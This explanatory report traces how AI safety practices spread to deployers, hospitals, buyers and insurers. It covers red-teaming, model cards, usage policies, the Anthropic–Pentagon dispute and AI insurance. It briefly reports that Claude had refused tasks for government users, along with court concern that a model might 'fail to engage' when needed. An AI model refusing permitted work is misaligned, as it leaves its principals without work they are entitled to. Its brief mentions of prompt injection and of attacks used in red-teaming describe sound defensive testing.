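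The clearest accounts of customers handing over safety work come from software security. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that participants at a March 2025 meeting of industry specialists described paying for popular models and leaving the companies that maintain them to deal with security flaws and licences. One participant disagreed about who was responsible, warning that "prompt injection is *your* problem", referring to attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) records that, at a later meeting, teams choosing outside models often relied on company agreements together with their own checks. These are remarks from small groups, but they show that some firms deliberately pay a developer to take over part of the work, much as Tsoy's model predicts.

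Other deployers test extensively themselves. Before launching two public chatbots, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, tested them with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones based on known attack methods. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports that the agency then began building a shared testing platform for its other teams. If hospitals skip tests because they lack the skills, as Nong and colleagues suspect, a shared platform like this would help them more than a stricter rule.

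## Do safety practices still work after another industry copies them?

Singapore's GovTech tested its chatbots before launch by attacking them, much as AI developers do with their models. The AI examples are too recent to show how well such copying works, but medicine has a longer record. Hospitals borrowed several practices from aviation, and researchers then counted deaths, complications and infections.

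### How the practices work in aviation

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear fault until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's plan. *Crew resource management*, which airlines began teaching around 1980, trains captains to invite objections and junior crew to raise them more and more directly until someone responds. Crews practise this in simulators and repeat the training throughout their careers.

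After the prototype of Boeing's B-17 bomber crashed in 1935 because the crew had taken off with the controls locked, test pilots wrote short checklists of steps that an expert might forget. On an airliner, one pilot typically reads out an item and the other confirms it. These checklists are written for pilots who already know how to fly.

US aviation adopted confidential incident reporting after a 1974 crash near Washington, in which a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and people with aviation experience read the reports and send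 out warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

Nobody knows how many lives each practice has saved, because better engines, simulators and ground-proximity alarms also made flying safer, and crashes are too rare to compare airlines easily. The evidence that crew training changes how pilots behave is stronger than the evidence that it prevents crashes. Pilots also have an unusually good reason to take the training seriously, since a crash could kill them too.

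### One surgical checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the sponges afterwards. *Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) traces the idea to the air accidents of the 1970s.

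In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a trial of the WHO surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. England and Wales told every hospital to adopt the checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted it. The Ontario patient numbers below come from *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

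| | Eight-hospital trial | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients after | 3,955 | 106,360 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% in the trial. In Ontario, they fell by about 8% and 1%, which could be due to chance. The Ontario study was large enough to detect a benefit like the trial's, since a 47% fall would have meant about 400 deaths in the second period, and the actual rate implies about 690. But the study can't rule out a modest benefit.

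The trial probably overestimated the checklist's effect. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching. Haynes and colleagues also tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of operations in which staff did all six rose only from 34% to 57%. That increase alone seems too small to explain why deaths fell by nearly half. At the four hospitals in richer countries, which are the most similar to Ontario's, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

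The Ontario study may equally have understated the checklist's benefit. Hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations, but these figures were self-reported, and a nurse can tick every box without anyone stopping to listen. Three months is also a short time to change how a surgical team works.

Later studies are inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 of them and found that complications fell in some but not in others. In one American study of 6,935 operations, deaths barely changed, but wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. None of the other six specialties changed significantly. With seven specialties, there is about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95^7) that at least one will appear to change significantly by luck, so the bowel surgery result needs some caution. Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016), in *World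 Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, found nearly 30% lower odds of death at a Chilean hospital after it adopted the checklist. That study covered 70,639 operations over several years, during which other things at the hospital may also have improved.

### Training and the authority to stop

A hospital can introduce a surgical checklist quickly, but getting senior surgeons to listen to nurses takes longer. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* reports that the most common barrier was resistance from individual team members, especially senior doctors. Airlines had created crew resource management to deal with this problem, but many hospitals adopted the checklist without it.

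The hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs copied more from aviation. They closed operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses could train together in its methods, and followed up with coaching. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals with the training and by 7% at 34 that had not yet had it. But the trained group started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the untrained group with 15, and both ended at 14. Hospitals with unusually bad results tend to improve anyway, so the training may not explain all of the difference. Neily and colleagues still found a larger fall in deaths at the trained hospitals after matching the groups statistically.

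A Michigan programme to reduce catheter infections also gave junior staff real authority. Doctors put catheters into large veins to deliver drugs, and bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. From 2004, intensive care units across the state adopted five simple precautions, such as washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Units also received regular reports of their infection rates. Peter Pronovost and colleagues found in 2006 that the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 18 months.

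England repeated the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% fall in infections in adult units. Because units joined in stages, Julian Bion and colleagues could check whether infections fell faster once staff had been trained, and they found that they did not. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care were also falling. Bion and colleagues concluded in 2013 that the decline was probably part of a wider improvement across the health service, which had been campaigning against hospital infections for years.

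The English case therefore shows that results can improve as a practice spreads without the practice causing much of the improvement. Michigan's study had no comparison group either, so some of the fall in infections there may have had other causes. Differences between the programmes might also explain a weaker effect in England. Researchers who spent time in the English units found that many staff saw the programme as one more government scheme, whereas Michigan's hospitals had largely recruited and pressed one another. English units also differed in how they detected and counted infections, which makes any comparison less certain.

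### Collecting reports without the rest of the system

Britain's National Patient Safety Agency copied incident reporting from aviation and received 135,247 reports from surgical specialties alone in the year to March 2008. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both industries, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating them. Aviation's system is useful mainly because experts pick out the important reports and somebody then changes a procedure or a chart.

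An industry that copies a reporting system can just as easily lose the protection for people who report. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gets relief from a penalty, while a nurse who reports a surgeon may get nothing but trouble at work. The number of reports also doesn't show whether patients are safer, because it can rise when there are more accidents or when people trust the system more.

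### Model cards reach American hospitals

Model cards spread from AI to medicine, though part of the idea had come from medicine. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a model should publish a one- or two-page card with it. The card would list the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its test results for different groups of people. They compared it to a reporting standard for medical prediction studies, the datasheets that come with electronic parts, and warning labels on food and toys.

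Reporting a model's results by group can reveal faults that an average hides. Suppose a model that reads skin photographs is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, an error rate of 5%. If 27 of those errors are among the 900 patients with light skin and 23 are among the 100 with dark skin, the error rates are 3% for light skin and 23% for dark skin. A clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin would want to know this before buying the model.

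AI developers widely adopted model cards, and their system cards are a longer version. But most of the evidence that the cards help is about how popular models are. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. More downloads don't mean that anyone chose a safer model or used it more carefully.

In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US government agency, made something similar a requirement for patient-record software. Nearly all hospitals have software certified by the agency, because they need it to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with its certified software had to let users see 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label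 comes off?* (2026) lists what these covered, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its training data, its known risks, and how well it worked. Companies also had to assess and manage their tools' risks.

Google's researchers probably influenced the form of this rule more than the decision to have one. ONC's slides on its proposal, *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), list model cards first among the efforts the agency wanted to support, but they also list "nutrition labels", datasheets and audits. The final rule did not prescribe any of these formats, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*. The agency had required health software to show the source of its clinical advice since 2012, years before anyone proposed a model card. The rule's official notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes this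 requirement and cites a 2019 call by the National Academy of Medicine for more openness about medical AI.

### Did anyone read them?

In December 2025, less than a year after the cards became compulsory, the agency proposed to abolish them. It had once estimated that they could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis tools. In the proposal (Federal Register, 2025), it wrote that there was "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one of the entries. It also had no public evidence that the cards had led any hospital to drop a bad tool or test one on its own patients. The agency also cited an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

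Software companies had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The companies had to pay for the cards, so they had a reason to say this. But the claim is easy to believe, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert will not stop to read about training data.

The lack of public evidence is less convincing than the agency made it sound. Hospitals don't normally publish records of who opened which screen, and a purchasing committee that rejected a tool after reading its card would have little reason to announce it. Nonalgorithmic points out, as some public comments did, that the main readers would be the people who buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. That suggests hospitals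 saw some value in it, although they were also defending a service that somebody else paid for.

Chang and colleagues found that hospital testing rose between 2023 and 2024, but this can't be evidence that the cards work, because companies didn't have to supply them until later.

The agency published its final decision on 28 October 2026. Both the cards and the risk-management duty end on 28 December, just under two years after they began. The agency had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification requirements but removed only 14, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. It kept its plan to end the cards. It may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, though Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says it is unclear whether that would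 include new disclosure requirements.

Hospitals and clinicians objected that the job of vetting AI would now fall on them, and they may not get lower prices in return. The agency assumes that companies will spend their savings on new technology instead, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Some researchers are still developing the format voluntarily. *SMART* adapts the original card for clinical AI, adding sections on safe use and on monitoring a tool after launch, but a better template doesn't show whether anybody acts on it.

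Checking a tool's decisions can reveal things that a description of it can't. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that it had not. Part of that gap may come from a cautious design that passes doubtful cases to a person. Even so, the hospitals and patients concerned learned something specific about how the system behaved because Medicare kept records and the lawsuit made them public.

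### Red teams and incident databases outside the AI companies

It is hard to tell how much of the red-teaming in other industries comes from AI developers. The term comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy, and computer security specialists adopted it long before today's chatbots existed. In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which hired testers attack the live systems of important financial firms. A bank that red-teams its chatbot today may be extending what its security team already did.

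GovTech's tests are firmer evidence that a deployer has adopted the practice for AI, because most of them drew on known attacks on language models. It is much less certain how well such tests work in general. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues found that organisations use the term "red-teaming" for exercises with quite different aims, methods and standards of reporting. An organisation that says it red-teamed a system may therefore have had experts attack it for a month, or had people ask it offensive questions for an afternoon.

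The number of faults a red team finds is also a poor measure of benefit. Imagine two banks whose testers each find 40 faults in a chatbot. The first bank lets its testers delay the launch, the same kind of authority the nurses in Michigan had, and repairs 35 of the faults. The second has already announced a launch date and repairs five. Both can truthfully report thorough testing that found 40 faults, but the second bank's customers will encounter seven times as many of them. To show that red-teaming helps deployers, a researcher would need to compare outcomes for customers of firms that do it with outcomes for customers of similar firms that don't, and few firms publish enough data for that.

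Incident databases are a more direct copy of aviation. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, is modeled on aviation's shared accident records. It has been useful to researchers, including Gao and colleagues, but it relies mostly on news stories and other public accounts, so it tends to record failures after someone has already been harmed and complained. Near misses with chatbots seldom reach a newspaper, whereas NASA's system collects reports of near misses from the people who made the mistakes.

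Firms that build or use AI products could collect those near misses themselves, though Gao and colleagues' respondents neglected this practice more than any other. The new state reporting laws don't cover a hospital clerk who notices that a transcription tool has invented a sentence. That clerk would need somewhere to send the report, some assurance of not getting into trouble for it, and a recipient who could warn the other hospitals using the same tool.

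## How do contracts, buyers and insurers pass on developers' rules?

A hospital or bank can choose whether to copy red-teaming or model cards, but it can't use a commercial AI model without agreeing to the developer's terms. Large customers and insurers also set terms, which can reinforce or undo the developer's safety norms.

### What a usage policy does

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to direct customers, resellers and "the end users of products or services integrating Claude", its AI model. Some of its bans apply to everybody, while other rules apply only to high-risk uses, which include legal, medical, credit, housing and employment advice, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary of the version in force since 12 November 2026. In those fields, a qualified person must review the AI's recommendations, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. Anthropic's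 *Usage policy update* of 2025 limited these requirements to output that consumers see, so they don't cover dealings between businesses.

An account holder who uses a bank's chatbot has probably never read the AI developer's rules. The developer requires the software firm that supplies the chatbot to follow its policy, and the firm has to include the rules in its own contract terms. Databricks, which sells data software, keeps a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its customer documentation. A software firm has a good reason to police its users, because it could lose access to the model if they break the rules.

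Developers find breaches mainly with automated systems that scan users' prompts and the model's answers. Anthropic can block a request, slow down an account or close it, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access and lets users contest its decisions. Scanning works best when the text itself shows the breach, as with a request for bomb-making instructions. It works badly for the rule on human review, because a developer can't tell from the text whether anyone at the bank reads the chatbot's advice before the customer does.

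Developers also set different limits on political uses. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans mass-producing campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic once banned all political content, but in 2025 it switched to narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. A candidate who used AI to write 10,000 personalised, truthful letters to voters would break OpenAI's rule but probably not Anthropic's, so OpenAI's ban does not keep AI out of campaigns.

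### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department has had a version called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the department typed and had no technical means of enforcing either limit. The department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, with both limits in place.

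That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its AI contracts, as part of a strategy that put speed first.

Anthropic limited Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. It also limited its use for surveillance, arguing that a promise to follow the law would not be enough because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

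On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes this label as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. The two threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

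Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. Hegseth then barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a company making army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

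### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who is a risk under the law at issue | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | Anyone who may "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |
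| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the other designation, by 2 votes to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The department had first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it, and the government later dropped the claim. Lin also cited an email from 4 March, the day after the designation. In it, the official who had written the case for the designation told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She stressed that the department could still choose any supplier it liked.

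The appeals court was more worried about future versions of Claude. Anthropic could train its contract limits into the next version, and the majority accepted that a defence system might then "fail to engage" when the military needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges also cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

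The majority's free speech reasoning relied on timing. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's point that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept giving it work. The department acted only when the contract talks failed. That failure explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but it is a weaker explanation for Hegseth's attempt, which Lin had blocked, to cut Anthropic off from contractors' unrelated business.

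*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

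A US federal court ruling lets the Pentagon, for now, keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still buy Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Yet the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays.

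### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. OpenAI said its contract had three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It also said the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater".

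On paper, OpenAI's limits cover everything the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. A letter that OpenAI (2026) sent to Amnesty International suggests why the Pentagon could accept them from OpenAI. It lists mass domestic surveillance among the *illegal* activities that OpenAI prohibits. If the ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal, it would not restrict a customer who has asked for all lawful uses. Anthropic wanted to rule out some surveillance that the law still allows. Similar red lines can therefore impose very different limits, though OpenAI may have secured more in the contract itself and says it also relies on technical safeguards.

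### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

One argument for letting developers refuse certain uses is that they know what their products can safely do. Anthropic had tested Claude and thought it would make dangerous mistakes in autonomous weapons. An engine maker might similarly refuse to certify an engine for a use it had not been built for. Another argument is that companies are ordinarily free to turn down business. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth himself said there were many others.

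Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the appeals court's ruling, warned that it makes contractors accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to such a designation.

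On the other side, voters can choose and remove the government but have no such control over Anthropic. If a few companies supply the best models, their usage policies could keep the military from doing things Congress has allowed. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the military could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to wait for a supplier's answer during an attack. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

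These arguments conflict less than the two sides suggest. A government can insist that a supplier permit all lawful uses and buy elsewhere if it refuses, which leaves both free to decide. Lin's ruling would allow that. The argument from democracy supports the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't justify punishing Anthropic in markets unrelated to the military. It also depends on lawmakers keeping up with the technology, and Anthropic argued that on surveillance they had not.

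### How buyers turn norms into conditions of sale

The Pentagon used its contracts to remove a developer's limits, but a large buyer can use the same method to demand more safety. Government contracts are powerful because their clauses can apply throughout a supply chain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two standard federal clauses on supply chain risks that can require contractors and subcontractors to find out where they use a banned product in government work, report it, and stop using it if told to. A small software firm three steps down the chain may have to comply even if it has never dealt with the Pentagon.

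Civilian buyers have used contracts to ask for disclosure. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies buying language models to obtain the supplier's usage policy and a model card or system card, among other documents. Developers had been publishing these by choice, so the instruction made an existing norm a condition of sale. The European Commission has backed template clauses that public bodies can add to AI contracts. The clauses are voluntary and matter most to town councils and hospitals that can't afford to have lawyers draft their own.

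A buyer that can't assess a supplier's safety work can ask for a certificate instead. The main one for AI certifies that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires the organisation to set an AI policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, assign responsibility, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that the organisation does these things. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

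ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, and the auditor doesn't decide whether a model is safe. Two medical software firms could both be certified even if one's tool invented sentences ten times as often as the other's, provided both had a process for dealing with errors. Audits for ISO 14001 and Responsible Care also checked management systems, not results, and had a mixed record. A hospital that asks for ISO/IEC 42001 certification is therefore right to ask for the product's test results too.

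### Boilers and electrical goods

Insurers have an even more direct reason than buyers to care about safety, because they pay when something goes wrong. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The next year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers inspected boilers before insuring them and regularly afterwards. Owners who ignored their advice could lose cover. Many customers valued the inspections as much as the insurance.

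Electricity brought a different problem, because insurers could not send an engineer to examine every lamp and switch. In 1894 William Henry Merrill, who had inspected wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, used money from fire insurers to set up what became Underwriters Laboratories. The laboratory tested samples of products and published lists of the products that passed. Insurers and local inspectors came to look for its label, so manufacturers had to meet its standards to sell their goods, even if they had no dealings with the insurers.

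It is hard to say how many lives either system saved, because boilers and wiring were also improving for other reasons. Insurance also wasn't enough by itself. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote boiler rules, and a national engineering code followed.

AI would probably need both laboratory tests and on-site inspections. A laboratory can test a model once for everyone who uses it, but only an on-site inspection would show that a hospital has deleted the recordings it needs for checking its notes.

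### When insurance makes firms safer

Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a firm has less reason to be careful when somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge them less if they are careful, make them pay part of each loss, refuse to cover them, or fund safety research.

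Trout's framework starts with what distorts a firm's decisions, because insurance can't do much good where a firm already has enough reason to be careful. One distortion is that a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer doesn't buy it.

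Now suppose an insurer covers the full $100 billion and charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $1 billion without the safeguard and $500 million with it, so the developer buys the safeguard and comes out $200 million ahead. If the insurer charged $1 billion either way, the developer would gain nothing from the safeguard and would have even less reason to buy it than before.

On the same figures, this is unlikely to happen unless the law requires it, because insurance and the safeguard together cost the developer $800 million a year, while going without both costs it an expected $100 million. A small policy wouldn't help much either, since the safeguard pays for itself only if the insurer covers more than $50 billion of the harm. Finding that much money for a risk nobody has measured would be very difficult.

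Trout finds other distortions among frontier developers, including the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, and less with ordinary product faults, because customers can already punish a firm for those by leaving.

Insurance often fails to help even where it could. Trout cites critics who found insurers setting prices too low in order to win business, and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information that might be used against them in court. New and fast-changing risks are especially hard to price because past claims are a poor guide to future ones.

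Trout therefore wants a narrow legal requirement for the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together, much as nuclear operators share one. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk itself. He thinks a broad requirement covering routine losses would be worse.

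Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit from more demand for it, though he says the company did not fund the research. The single insurer he proposes would not need to cut prices or lower its standards to win customers, but it would also have no competitor to correct it if it judged a risk badly.

### What insurers have done about AI

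Many insurers' first response to generative AI was to avoid covering it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which is broad enough to include a sentence that an AI tool invented in a patient's notes. AIG said it had no plans then to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

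An exclusion gives a firm some reason to be careful, because the firm has to pay for its own losses. But it applies equally to careful and careless firms. A hospital that checks every AI-written note loses the same cover as one that checks none, and neither gets an inspector's advice.

A few specialists offer AI cover instead. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI errors. It tests a customer's AI system first and pays if the system later performs much worse than it did in testing. Trout's employer launched the same year with a model closer to that of Underwriters Laboratories. The company publishes a safety standard for AI agents, has agents audited against it and insures those that pass.

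Both firms therefore link cover to evidence about the safety of a customer's finished product. A hospital wouldn't obviously get a lower premium if the underlying model's developer tested it for longer or published a better safety framework. Without such a discount, insurance gives the hospital no extra reason to choose a more careful developer.

Developers seem to have little insurance relative to the claims they could face. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a single copyright lawsuit from authors. Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes and least for faulty products, but insurers have so far concentrated on faulty products and mostly left catastrophes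 uncovered.

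## How does the pace of AI development change the way other organisations work?

An insurer may test a hospital's AI tool this spring, and by next spring the tool may use a different model. Contracts, certificates and insurance policies describe a product as it was on one day, but AI developers keep replacing their models. Developers took this habit from the software industry, which had spent years learning when frequent releases are safe.

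### Where fast release came from

Businesses once bought a program on a disc and waited a year or more for the next version, but websites removed the need to wait. In 2009 two engineers at the photo-sharing site Flickr, John Allspaw and Paul Hammond, described how their company released changes more than ten times a day. This way of working, which became known as *continuous delivery*, keeps software ready to release at any moment. Programmers make small changes, and automated tests check each one before it goes out. When something breaks, the team has only a few lines of code to search and can go back to the previous version.

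Most of the evidence for continuous delivery comes from DORA, a research programme that Google now owns. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* lists its four original measures: how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail, and how long the team takes to restore service. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that the best teams released 46 times as often as the worst, and their changes failed about a fifth as often. Many managers had assumed they had to choose between speed and reliability.

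These figures come from surveys, so they may partly reflect well-run companies doing most things well. The fast teams also used automated tests, kept a record of every change, worked in small batches and could undo a release quickly. A company that releases more often without these practices can't expect the same results.

Facebook's engineers once worked under the motto "move fast and break things", accepting some faults in order to work faster. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg replaced it with "move fast with stable infrastructure", but the new version was harder to remember and hardly anyone outside the company repeated it. Stable infrastructure matters a good deal more for a hospital or an airline than for a social network, where a ten-minute failure mostly annoys people.

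### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file describing new signs of attack. The file relied on 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing one from memory it had no access to, and Windows crashed.

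An automated checker had passed the file because the checker itself had a bug. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble because none had used the twenty-first item. CrowdStrike relied on the checker and that record instead of trying the file on test machines first.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so they couldn't receive the corrected file and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and banks and broadcasters lost service. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, with health care companies losing the most.

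CrowdStrike's release resembled good continuous delivery in some ways, since the change was small, a program had checked it, and the company reversed it in little more than an hour. But CrowdStrike had sent the file to everybody at once and couldn't undo the change on computers that had already crashed. Customers could stay on an older version of the main program, but that option didn't cover these files. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases these files in stages and lets customers delay them.

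A change to an AI model that thousands of firms use over the internet could fail in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this risk by letting customers stay on a fixed version of a model until the developer switches it off.

### How often the models change

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company could retire each current model, which is a year after the model's release. Subtracting a year from those dates shows that Anthropic released 15 models on 12 days between 5 February and 9 November 2026, or one release day about every 25 days. OpenAI released models faster than that for part of the autumn. endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, lists seven OpenAI releases between 26 October and 19 November, and OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that three of them came out on two consecutive days.

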